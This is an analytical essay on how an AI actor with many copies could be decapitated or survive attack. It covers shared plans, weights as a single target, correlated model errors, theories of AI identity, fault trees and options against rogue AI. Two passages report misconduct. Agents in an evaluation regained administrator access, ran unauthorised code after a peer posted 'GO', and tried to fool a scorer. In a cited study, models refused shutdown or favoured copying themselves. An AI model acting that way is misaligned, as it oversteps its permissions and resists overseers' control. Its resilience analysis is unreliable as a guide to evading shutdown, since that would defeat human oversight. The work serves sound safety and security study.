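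CDA23 emerged about 30 hours after the earlier coordinators disappeared, which shows that the group could produce another coordinator from its remaining agents without a procedure for choosing one. The 30 hours is an imperfect measure of *R*, because CDA23 was mainly coordinating different work and may have started before anyone noticed it.

The board outlasted the group. After 13 July, later agents rediscovered it and also began signing their messages, sending many more signed messages than the first group had. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared store and used it to regain administrator access to the service. These agents had not taken part in the earlier work, and most of those that had were probably no longer running. Shutting down every member of the first group on 13 July would therefore not have ended the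 group's influence, as long as its store remained readable and somebody started new agents that could reach it.

OpenAI's security software raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. The next day it disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the main model's family and locked away the weights, which also prevented anyone from starting new copies. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Because OpenAI removed the agents, the message storage and the weights within days of each other, the outcome doesn't show which removal would have been enough.

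The incident is limited evidence about a war between AI actors. Wijk and colleagues investigated events only up to 13 July, and almost all their data starts on 7 July, so the first board and the later wave are much less well documented. They had too much material to read themselves and left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They warn that it made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. It might have made the stories of owners, successors and countdowns tidier than what happened. The agents also faced almost no resistance until 13 July, and they had not prepared for an enemy deliberately hunting their coordinators or writing lies on their board.

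### Deleting a plan and corrupting it

The damage from deleting a plan depends on how hard its contents are to recover. The July agents took only hours to work out how to produce flags, so losing this method would have delayed them only briefly. Some of their knowledge about the scorer would have been harder to replace, because agents had ended their own runs to obtain it and the group would have needed new volunteers to relearn it. *R* for a deleted plan is therefore the time needed to recover or rediscover whatever the work needs to continue. A backup can reduce this to minutes.

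A false entry can do more damage than a missing one. The July agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have submitted their flags and received full marks. The founder passed the mistake on in its notes, the successor organised much of its work around it, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. OpenAI points out that this did not improve their scores. Nobody had planted the error, but a planted one could presumably have had the same effect, with the agents looking busy to each other and to anyone watching while making no progress.

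Other mistakes on the board did not last nearly as long. The agents' machines reset from time to time, and one agent claimed to have found a pattern that predicted the next wave of resets. Any agent could check this by waiting, and when the wave did not come, others soon rejected the theory. To test the belief about the scorer, an agent had to submit its answer, which ended its run before it could learn the result. This fits the earlier experiments, in which teams of models resisted malicious members on maths problems that each model could check for itself. An attacker's false entry is therefore more likely to survive if copies cannot check it without giving something up.

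A very short entry on a shared board can change what an agent does. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning that its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent then wrote GO on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. An opponent able to post on such a board could write HOLD just as easily, and until 13 July the agents could not tell who had written a message.

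Keeping several copies of a plan helps against the destruction of one copy much more than against corruption. Suppose the five-site actor keeps full copies at A, B and C, and each takes in changes from the other two every minute. A bomb on A destroys nothing that B and C lack. But a false entry at A reaches the other two within a minute, and so does a command to erase the whole plan. The actor can also keep old versions that no copy can alter, but as with the checkpoints of a corrupted coordinator, it has to know which of them are older than the intrusion.

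A false entry in the list can do more damage than losing the list temporarily. In a hypothetical example, if the list vanishes and the actor restores it after 20 minutes, its 500 copies lose at most 167 hours of work between them. If a false entry sends 200 copies after the wrong target for three hours, they lose 600 hours and may also damage something their principals wanted to leave alone.

### Copies that carry the plan with them

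If copies must fetch every task from the store and each task takes ten minutes, all 500 copies will be idle within ten minutes of the store failing. If each copy instead holds its next six hours of tasks, the actor has up to six hours to rebuild the store before any copy runs out. A store that takes an hour to rebuild is therefore a head in the first case but not in the second.

The drawback of local plans is that they go out of date. If the officials call off an operation at noon, a copy that last read the plan at 11 a.m. may carry on until 5 p.m. Standing instructions have the same weakness. A copy can avoid most of this problem by checking the store before each task and using its own list only when it cannot reach the store. An attacker can still keep the copies working from an old plan by cutting them off from the store, which may be useful to the attacker if the old plan is a bad one.

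Copies can also protect the plan as a whole by each keeping a part of it. Suppose the plan has 600 tasks and each copy stores a random tenth of them. A task disappears only if no surviving copy has it. With *m* survivors, the chance of this is

0.9^*m*.

If an attacker destroys 90 percent of the 500 copies, leaving 50, each task has about a 0.5 percent chance of being lost, so the actor can expect to lose about three of its 600 tasks. With 20 survivors, it can expect to lose about 73. But anyone who captures a single copy learns a tenth of the plan.

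A local version also helps a copy notice corruption, because the copy can compare it with the store. The teammate that replaced the missing file in July could do so because it had kept its own version. Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that had asked everyone to leave a shared file alone, then saw that somebody had changed it. The agent knew what the file should contain and decided to change it back before the next job used the wrong version.

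The board protected the agents' memories in return. When an agent's machine reset, the agent lost its most recent memories, but anything it had posted stayed on the board. Agents seem to have started backing up their notes there for this reason, and one later found messages it did not remember sending. To make that agent forget what it had learned, an attacker would have had to reset the machine and wipe the board before the agent could copy its notes from one to the other.

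## Do copies with the same weights form a single target?

The five-site actor's 500 copies have their own memories and tasks but run on the same weights, so the weights look like the one thing an attacker could target to disable every copy. The weights are a file that somebody could delete, a common cause of how all the copies behave and, on some theories, the actor itself. Each of these descriptions suggests a different attack.

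### Deleting the file

The weights file is a single target only if one party holds every copy. Companies that sell access to closed models come close, because their customers send requests over the internet and never receive the weights. If the government in the example had rented its 500 copies this way, the company could stop them all by closing one account. It would not have to delete the weights, just as OpenAI locked away its research model's weights in July 2026 without deleting them.

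Nobody can withdraw a model in this way once anyone can download it. Mistral, a French AI company, offered a preview of its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that the company planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before it published the weights. Mistral could still have withheld the model during those weeks. On 29 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the company had released the weights on Hugging Face. Mistral now advertises that organisations can run the model on their own machines. It could take the file down from Hugging Face, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. A licence gives Mistral grounds to sue someone who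 misuses the model, but it doesn't stop their copy from running.

An actor that uses a downloadable model can lose all its copies and download another. It is more vulnerable if it has trained the model further for its own work, because the altered weights exist only where the actor has stored them. If an attacker destroys every copy of those weights, a new download restores only the original model.

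Deleting the weight files also doesn't immediately stop copies that are already running, because their computers have loaded the weights into memory. If an intruder wiped every disk at site C, the 100 copies there could keep running until the machines restarted, and an engineer who noticed before then could save the weights from memory to a new disk.

### Moving the file and running it

Large 4 has one trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. At one byte per parameter, the file takes up 1 terabyte, which fits on a single ordinary disk. Sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes

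8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds,

or a little over 13 minutes. During the half-hour flight of Carter's land-based missile, a site that learned of the launch at once could send the file to two new places, one after the other. A submarine's missile, with its 10-minute flight, would arrive before the first transfer had finished. With a connection a tenth as fast, the transfer would take more than two hours.

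Running the model requires much more equipment than storing it. Large models run on specialized chips called accelerators, and a common type has 80 gigabytes of memory. The actor would need at least 13 of these to hold a terabyte of weights. That leaves only 40 gigabytes for everything the copies must keep in memory while they work, so in practice the actor would want more. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the minimum to seven, usually with some loss of accuracy. According to Franzen, Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its parameters, about a twentieth of the total, for each fragment of text. This saves computing time but little memory, because the next fragment may need different parameters.

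Computing capacity may therefore be scarcer than the file. One set of accelerators can run many copies at once, so the 100 copies at a site might all depend on the same few chips. If missiles destroyed four of the five sites, the surviving file would be enough to restart all 500 copies, but the fifth site might be able to run only its own 100. An attacker who cannot eliminate the file can still limit how many copies run by destroying accelerators or cutting off their power and networks.

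Capacity matters even more if the attacker eliminates the file. An actor that lost every copy of a closed model would have to switch to another model or train a replacement. Mistral trained Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. If the actor needed a similar training run, *R* would be at least two months, and much longer if it had only a few dozen accelerators.

### One flaw in every copy

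An attacker may be able to disable all 500 copies without deleting anything, by finding something that makes them all fail in the same way, such as a bad update. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then began giving violent and deceptive advice on unrelated subjects, while a version trained on secure code did not. If an intruder slipped similar examples into the training data for the five-site actor's next update, every copy could be affected on the day the update went out. The officials could reduce the danger by installing each update at one site first and keeping the old weights, but an intruder could design a fault that appears only after the other sites have installed the update.

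A misleading input could have the same effect without changing the weights. Suppose a forged report has a 1 percent chance of fooling a copy. If the copies make mistakes independently, the report will fool about five of the 500, and the rest can correct them. If they all make the same mistakes, the report has a 1 percent chance of fooling all 500 and otherwise fools none. The average is five in both cases, but in the second, if an attacker sends 300 different reports, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one will fool every copy.

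If the model is downloadable, the attacker can make these attempts in private by running the same weights, then send only a report that worked. Publishing the weights makes a model almost impossible to withdraw but much easier to study. These private tests are less reliable if a government has secretly trained the model further.

Real copies fall between these two extremes. Most evidence on how similar their mistakes are comes from comparing different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

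Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of job applicants for interview. With 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. Part of this gap is harmless, since any competent judge would turn down a very weak applicant. But the gap suggests that an input that gets past one model has a good chance of getting past many.

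*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even stronger resemblance in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The practical effect of this is easy to calculate. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair has an error correlation of *ρ*, their average is as good as that of

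*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and 500 would be worth only 1.3. At a typical human correlation of 0.2, 500 forecasters would be worth about five. A vote among 500 similar copies would therefore offer little protection against a mistake that comes naturally to the model.

Two copies of one model should make even more similar mistakes than two different models, but this is an inference. Copies can still behave differently because they have read different things and most systems add some randomness to word choice. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents vetoed another's proposal, although nearly all of the agents ran on the same model. Shared weights are most dangerous when every copy receives the same input in similar circumstances, for instance through the shared plan.

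Running half the copies on a second model would protect the actor well against a bad update, since the update would reach only 250 copies. It would protect less well against misleading inputs if accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. It would also be expensive, because a site running both models would have to hold two sets of weights. If both models were Large 4's size, the site would need at least 25 accelerators instead of 13.

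### Resuming a plan without communicating

The resemblance between copies can also help the actor recover. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for every fragment of text and uses them to choose the next one. These results can include a plan it has not yet written down. Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment in which Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers found that before Claude began the second line, it had already chosen "rabbit" to end it.

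If the machine fails halfway through that line, a copy with the same weights can read the text so far and recalculate nearly the same intermediate results, including the intended rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a different model would have to form its own plan from the same text and might well end the line with "habit". If they are right, a replacement with the same weights can recover some of what its predecessor was about to do, as well as what it recorded. This helps because notes are always slightly out of date, though for a long operation it probably matters less than having good notes.

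In *The Pando Problem*, Kulveit (2025) argues that similar AIs could coordinate without communicating. If one system expects another with the same training to reason as it does, it can treat its own conclusion as evidence of what the other will conclude. He supports this with decision theory and analogies but does not test it.

Suppose 300 surviving copies of the five-site actor lose contact with each other, and each has the same list of 600 open tasks. If every copy decides to do the most urgent task first, all 300 will do the same task. If each picks a task at random, they will cover about 236 different tasks between them. But if the copies are numbered from 1 to 300 and each takes the task with its own number, they will cover 300 tasks without communicating. Since the copies are alike, each can reasonably expect the others to think of this rule, but the rule works only because they have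 different numbers. An opponent running the same weights might also guess the rule, and so know where to expect each copy.

### Which part is the individual?

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what the individual is when an AI has many copies. Kulveit compares the problem to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah that grow from one root system. Each trunk is in a sense a separate tree, since the others stay standing if it is cut down, but the grove is also a single organism. Kulveit suggests that an AI individual could be one conversation, a model, a family of successive models, a character that a model plays, or a loose collective of many AIs. He doesn't choose between them, and warns against assuming that AIs have the stable, bounded selves of humans.

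The simplest theory, that the individual is the weights, has an awkward consequence in a war. Suppose the government and its opponent have both downloaded Large 4. If the weights were the actor, it would be fighting itself, and neither side could destroy it without destroying its own agents. Kulveit makes a related point by asking readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and make their hands fence. The hands can't have a real fight, because the same brain controls both. But copies on opposite sides share only weights, not memories or instructions, so each side can surprise the other.

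The copies' goals therefore seem to matter more than their weights. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes having the same model from sharing a context or a reward. Developers could, for example, have Claude and GPT take turns writing a response and train them as one player. The two would then share an incentive despite their different weights, whereas the copies that fight for the two governments have the same weights but opposing goals. This supports treating a group as one actor if its members work towards common goals, whichever models they run on.

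The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin summarise his objections to the alternatives. The model is an abstract function that does not change as a conversation goes on, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. He also rejects the idea that the user talks to a particular machine, because a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas.

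Chalmers's preferred candidate is a thread, which he defines as a series of running instances, each of which receives the conversation's history from the one before. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes this definition. On this view, the five-site actor consists of about 500 individuals, one for each copy's history. A thread can survive the loss of its machine and even a change of model, as long as some model continues from the history. Congdon objects that the history can continue after the character the user was talking to is gone, as when the user tells the model to act as a Python interpreter and output only code.

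Beckmann and Butlin also deny that a mind survives a change of model. They point out that a new model discards its predecessor's intermediate results and calculates its own, and conclude that a conversation handed to another model contains two minds in succession. They think the stronger candidate is the virtual instance, which is one model running one conversation on whatever machines process it.

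They add two candidates based on personas, stable characters such as the helpful assistant that a model usually plays. The individual could be the stretch of one conversation in which a single persona is active, or the machinery in a model that produces the persona wherever it appears. In a small experiment with the model Qwen 3 32B, they started from a conversation that had drifted into a persona claiming to be conscious. When they asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. After they altered the stored intermediate results by about 15 percent, without changing the text or the weights, it called itself a "language model" all ten times.

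They describe the result as preliminary, but if the persona is the individual, an intruder with access to a machine's memory could remove one individual and install another while every copy kept running. The persona might also appear in another system. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, argues that people can recognise the same character in different systems, and that a system can persist after its character has changed.

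Others doubt that there is one individual to find. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because too little connects one step of a model's processing to the next for anyone to persist through a conversation. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, lists candidates from the abstract model to a single conversation and argues that nobody has to choose among them. When a chatbot writes "I am still learning", the word "I" makes sense only if it refers to something beyond the present conversation, but when it denies having made a remark in another window, "I" has to mean this conversation alone.

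The theories imply different answers about the same strike. Suppose an attacker destroys all the five-site actor's weight files and running copies, but the records survive and the government loads a different model to continue the work.

| The individual is | It ends when | After the change of model |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No file or running copy of them is left | It has ended |
| A virtual instance | Its conversation stops or passes to another model | All 500 have ended |
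| A thread | No model takes up its history | All 500 continue |
| A persona | No model plays that character any more | It continues if the new model plays it |
| The collective | Its members stop acting together | It continues |

### What models treat as their own end

The theories might also affect how AI agents behave, if an agent resists whatever it believes would end it. Hao and Ho (2026) tested this in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, using five models with public weights. They trained separate versions of each model to identify with its weights, a running process, a model family, a goal or a set of preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short answers about what it was and what would end it. The answers included no preferences and no statement that ending was bad.

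The researchers then asked the models to approve or reject a proposal to shut down the current deployment, delete its parameters and give its work to a substitute. The table shows the average approval rates in percent.

| The model identifies with | An identical copy takes over | An unrelated model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (untrained) | 47 | 58 |
| Its weights | 74 | 18 |
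| Its goal | 95 | 52 |
| Its running process | 11 | 5 |

Models trained to identify with their weights mostly accepted shutdown if the same weights would continue running elsewhere, and mostly refused otherwise. Those trained to identify with their running process refused in both cases, since the process would end either way. Models that identified with their weights also approved making an extra copy of themselves 53 percent of the time, even though the copy would not improve the work, compared with 15 percent for models without this training.

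The models chose between options in imagined scenarios and had no tools for resisting anything. Hao and Ho do not show that an agent would act on such preferences. If it did, the officials could probably easily switch off one site of an actor that identified with its weights, but might meet resistance when they tried to withdraw the model altogether. An actor that identified with its goal might accept the withdrawal if another model would pursue the same goal. Copies that favoured making more copies would also give an attacker more places to hit, and the officials more places to search if they wanted to stop the work.

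### Ending the actor and stopping it

An attacker can stop the actor without ending it. Shanahan notes that a computer can suspend a language model between two fragments of text for any length of time without affecting what it eventually writes. Suppose an attacker cuts the power to all five sites for a week. All 500 copies stop, but the weights and the records of their work are still on disk. When the power returns, the same weights can process the same records and carry on from where they were. On any theory in the first of these tables, the actor could have survived. But if the networks it was defending could hold out for only a day, the strike was still a successful decapitation, because *R* (a week) was longer than *T* (a day).

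On some theories, an attacker can also destroy the actor without stopping its operation for long. If the government loses every file of its model but can load a different one in an hour, the individual that consisted of the old weights is gone. The strike has still failed if the operation could wait a day, because after that hour agents with the same tasks, the same keys and perhaps a slightly different way of working attack the opponent's networks again.

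Someone planning a decapitation strike can therefore ignore theories of identity and compare *R* with *T*. Courts and negotiators are less free to do so. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that when an AI causes harm, the law must identify which AI did it before it can hold anyone accountable, which is unusually difficult because AIs can copy, split and merge. A negotiator would face a similar difficulty if the copies that accepted a ceasefire ran on weights that had since been replaced. The new model could read the agreement in the shared plan, but the other side would have to decide whether to trust it to interpret the terms as the old one had.

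## What must a strike hit when the parts can replace one another?

The five-site actor keeps spares of nearly everything, so losing one part rarely stops it for long. An attacker has to work out which parts must be disabled together. Safety engineers do similar work with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a serious failure and traces the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), American nuclear regulators issued a manual on the method in 1981, two years after the Three Mile Island accident. NASA came to value it after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

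A minimal cut set is the smallest group of parts whose joint loss stops a function. If any one of them survives, losing the rest is not enough. A set with one member is a single point of failure, as IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* notes. The entry for *minimal cut set* in AIChE's chemical engineering glossary covers human failures as well as broken components, so a set can include both officials and buildings.

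A function can have several minimal cut sets. Running any copy has only one, all five sites, because each site holds the weights. The shared plan also has one, sites A, B and C. Signing has ten, because losing any three of the five key shares blocks it and there are ten ways to choose three sites from five. If an order to cease fire needs a signature, it has those ten plus an eleventh, which consists of the two officials.

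### The odds for each function

Suppose the attacker fires one missile at each site, and each missile succeeds or fails independently. The table shows the percent chance of stopping each function.

| Function | Sites the attacker must destroy | If each missile has a 90% chance | If each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running any copies | All five | 59 | 3 |
| Reading the shared plan | A, B and C | 73 | 13 |
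| Signing new orders | Any three | 99 | 50 |
| Coordination that cannot pause | A | 90 | 50 |

In the 90 percent column, the first figure is 0.9⁵ and the second is 0.9³. The third is the sum of the chances of destroying exactly three sites (7.3 percent), exactly four (32.8 percent) and all five (59.0 percent). Destroying any three sites blocks signing with the key, but erasing the plan requires destroying three particular sites. The same actor is therefore easy to decapitate if the attacker only needs to stop it authorising anything new, and fairly hard if the attacker must destroy every copy.

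An attacker with only three missiles would do best to aim them at A, B and C. The strike would have a 73 percent chance of erasing the plan, blocking signing and removing the running coordinator. Losing those three sites would also prevent the appointment of a new coordinator if that requires a majority of sites. But 200 copies would still be running at D and E, with the weights and whatever authority they already had.

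If the attacker fires a second missile at each site and the missiles fail independently, each site has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, and the chance of destroying all five rises to 95 percent. The owner can respond by adding sites, but each extra site helps only a little against weapons this reliable. With one missile per site, a sixth site lowers the attacker's chance of destroying them all from 59 to 53 percent, and the owner needs twelve sites to bring it below 30 percent.

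The losses also have to overlap in time. If the government can equip a replacement site and give it a new key share within a week, an attacker who destroys one site every two weeks will never have three disabled at once.

### Failures that arrive together

These figures assume that sites fail independently, which is often wrong. Amazon's cloud business divides each region into availability zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. At the start of March 2026, Iranian drone strikes disabled two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates at once and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers who relied on the other zones for backup lost service. The third Emirati zone kept working, but some of its services worked less well because they depended on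 the other two, according to an Amazon statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

The drones hit the two Emirati buildings directly, and a nearby strike damaged the one in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon's data centres in both countries were still offline, so *R* for the buildings was more than six months. It was probably much shorter for customers who could run elsewhere, since Amazon was already moving work to other regions in March, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. Other customers permanently lost data, according to Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently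 Deleting Customer Data* (2026). Amazon makes customers responsible for their own remote backups, so those who lost data presumably had none.

Shared causes don't always favour the attacker. If all five missiles use one guidance system that works 90 percent of the time, each site still has a 90 percent chance of destruction, but the strike destroys either all five or none. Compared with missiles that fail independently, this raises the chance of eliminating every copy from 59 to 90 percent and lowers the chance of blocking signing from 99 to 90 percent.

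A shared cause of failure is dangerous for the owner because it can make a very unlikely event, all the sites failing at once, fairly common. If each of five sites is down one day in ten for reasons of its own, all five are down together one day in 100,000. If they also share a power grid that fails one day in 100, they are all down together about a thousand times as often.

### Random losses and attacks on hubs

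How the parts are connected also affects what an attacker should hit. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two kinds of simulated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, the links were random, so most nodes had a similar number. In the other, called scale-free, new nodes tended to join nodes that already had many links, which produced a few heavily connected hubs. The researchers removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between those that remained.

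Removing the 5 percent of nodes with the most links doubled the average distance between nodes in the scale-free network, while removing 5 percent at random didn't change it. The random network, which had no real hubs, reacted about equally to both. As more of the best-connected nodes were removed, the scale-free network broke apart after losing about 18 percent of its nodes, compared with 28 percent for the random one. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes broke apart after losing about 3 percent, or fewer than 190 nodes.

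Later work has mostly confirmed the simulations but has narrowed what they imply. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks* repeated the comparison with another measure of how well a network connects its nodes, and again found that random failures did little harm. *Least Effort Strategies for Cybersecurity* reports a similar weakness in networks of cities joined by fibre-optic cable, but adds that closer cooperation between internet providers reduces it. Each node on the Internet map was a whole network run by one organisation, and a single bomb could rarely destroy one. Network engineers have objected that the routers with the most links tend to be near the Internet's edges, where losing one cuts off its customers but leaves the core intact.

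The simulations also leave out repair. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review by Albert and Barabási, acknowledges that robustness almost always involves how a system behaves over time, which removal experiments of this kind ignore. A team of 500 copies under one coordinator is an extreme hub network. Losing 25 copies at random would barely affect it, but losing the coordinator would cut all its connections. If site B can start another coordinator in 30 seconds, though, the team soon has a hub again. The network result helps an attacker decide where to aim first, but is little help in predicting how long the damage will last.

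### What every site depends on

An attacker who can't destroy five sites might look for something all five need, such as a power grid, a network provider, a cloud account or a chip supplier. If losing it stops them all, it is a minimal cut set with one member.

States have begun to treat data centres as targets. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones disabled three belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reported that two strikes in two days disabled several parts of a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga, and DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* describes a further attack in Vladimir. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in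 attack on AI ambitions* (2026) and Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) presented such strikes as blows to Russian AI. They may well slow a country's AI work, but a particular model can keep running if its weights survive and its owner finds enough chips.

*AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centres with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It also considers non-explosive attacks through satellites, software or supply chains, as well as propaganda that stirs up local resentment of data centres and the power and water projects they need.

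Cutting off some of these supplies takes effect much faster than cutting off others. A provider can close an account in minutes. If every site has generator fuel for two days, a four-day blackout stops the copies only for the last two. A ban on selling new chips to the government stops nothing at first, because its existing chips keep working. But if a missile then destroys site A, the ban could mean that replacing it takes years instead of weeks. An attacker can therefore use an embargo to prolong the effects of a later strike.

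### RAND's options against a rogue AI

Choosing targets is much harder if nobody knows where the copies are. Vermeer (2025) considered this problem for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He defined a rogue AI as one that operates outside human control in ways its developers or users did not intend. He considered only the most extreme cases, in which the AI has spread worldwide or probably will, and threatens humanity or the American government's survival. He examined three responses that might have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly on its own.

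The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, sending out electromagnetic pulses that induce high voltages in wires and can ruin electronics. A single explosion would produce strong fields over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and large data centres may have good shielding too. The power grid is probably more vulnerable, so the attack could cripple the electricity and communications people need to fight the AI while leaving much of the AI's hardware intact. It would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear states, and nobody can find out how well it works without carrying it out.

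The US government could try to isolate the copies from each other by shutting down the Internet. The largest network operators could withdraw the routes that tell traffic where to go, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States. The government could also shut off the root servers, which help computers turn website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more practicable because nine of the 12 organisations that run them are American. But other computers also store the records, so many lookups would still work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

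The government could also attack the physical connections. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, which resembles the result for hubs. Private cables and satellites would still carry some traffic. Even successfully shutting down the routes would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI, and people would have to coordinate the hunt for its copies without the Internet.

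A partial shutdown would probably hinder the spread of copies much more than their coordination. Sending a terabyte of weights over a one-megabit-per-second satellite link would take about three months, but a 1,000-character order would arrive almost at once.

Vermeer's third option is to use other AI programs. "Digital vermin" would spread across computers and use up the capacity the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete it. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other options, though highly speculative. A hunter might itself escape control if given enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI, but might lose if tightly restricted. The hunter's main advantage is that it could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal capacity from scattered machines.

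Vermeer doubts that any of the three would be reliable, and concludes that governments should focus on prevention and on planning together in advance. But he excluded local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better where the targets are known, so his pessimism applies much less to an actor at five known sites. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about rogue AI, and suggests that even physical force may become ineffective once an AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy.

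### Sabotage before the AI exists

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose attacking earlier, while a rival is still developing the AI. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that might produce superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks), because the rival could use it to dominate them. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Attacks could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

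In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that today's leading projects are easy to sabotage. Their data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years.

Critics doubt that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from an institute that favours halting the development of superhuman AI, notes that developers monitor training closely and can return to the last good version of a model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI hardware may be harder to sabotage widely because it can be of several types and belong to several organisations. MIRI's author also describes war games in which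 sabotage repeatedly slowed the United States and China but never halted either, though the sample was small. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that owners can rebuild data centres, move training to other sites or put it underground, and that an attack might provoke severe retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend more on protection, leaving less for research, and they hope only to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years while states develop ways to verify an agreement. Part of the disagreement is about *T*. A six-month delay may let the saboteur overtake a rival that is two months ahead, but it only postpones the outcome if nobody can use the time to catch up or negotiate.

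These attacks would do much less damage to an existing AI actor. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes, but a few dozen may be enough to run a finished one. Sabotaging the government's next model would leave all 500 copies of the current one running.

### Decapitation or destruction?

Decapitation removes what directs an opponent's forces, and for an AI actor the copies are the forces. A useful test is whether the strike leaves any copies that could do the work if somebody directed them. If the attacker destroys three of the five sites, 200 copies keep running but cannot get a new signed order, so the strike is a decapitation as far as new orders are concerned. If the attacker cuts the power to all five sites, no copy can carry out an order, so the blackout disables the actor's forces until the power returns.

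The two overlap when the actor keeps its heads in the same buildings as its forces. To block signing, the attacker has to destroy three of the five sites, which also destroys 300 of the 500 copies. If the government kept its key shares in five small offices instead, three bombs could block signing without destroying any copies. Steinbruner thought a small strike on nuclear command could similarly leave most of the weapons intact.

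Cutting off only the copies' direction is also riskier for the attacker than cutting off their power, which stops them completely. Without direction, the copies may keep following standing instructions, and nobody would be able to call them off.

### Knowing what is left

An attacker who wants to destroy every copy must know every site. Suppose intelligence officers are only 80 percent sure that the actor has no sixth site, and each missile has a 90 percent chance of success. Firing two missiles at each of the five known sites then gives a 76 percent chance of eliminating every copy, and firing more at those sites cannot raise this above 80 percent. Blocking the key does not require knowing every site. An attacker who knows only four of the five sites and fires one missile at each still has a 95 percent chance of destroying at least three shares, which is enough to block the key.

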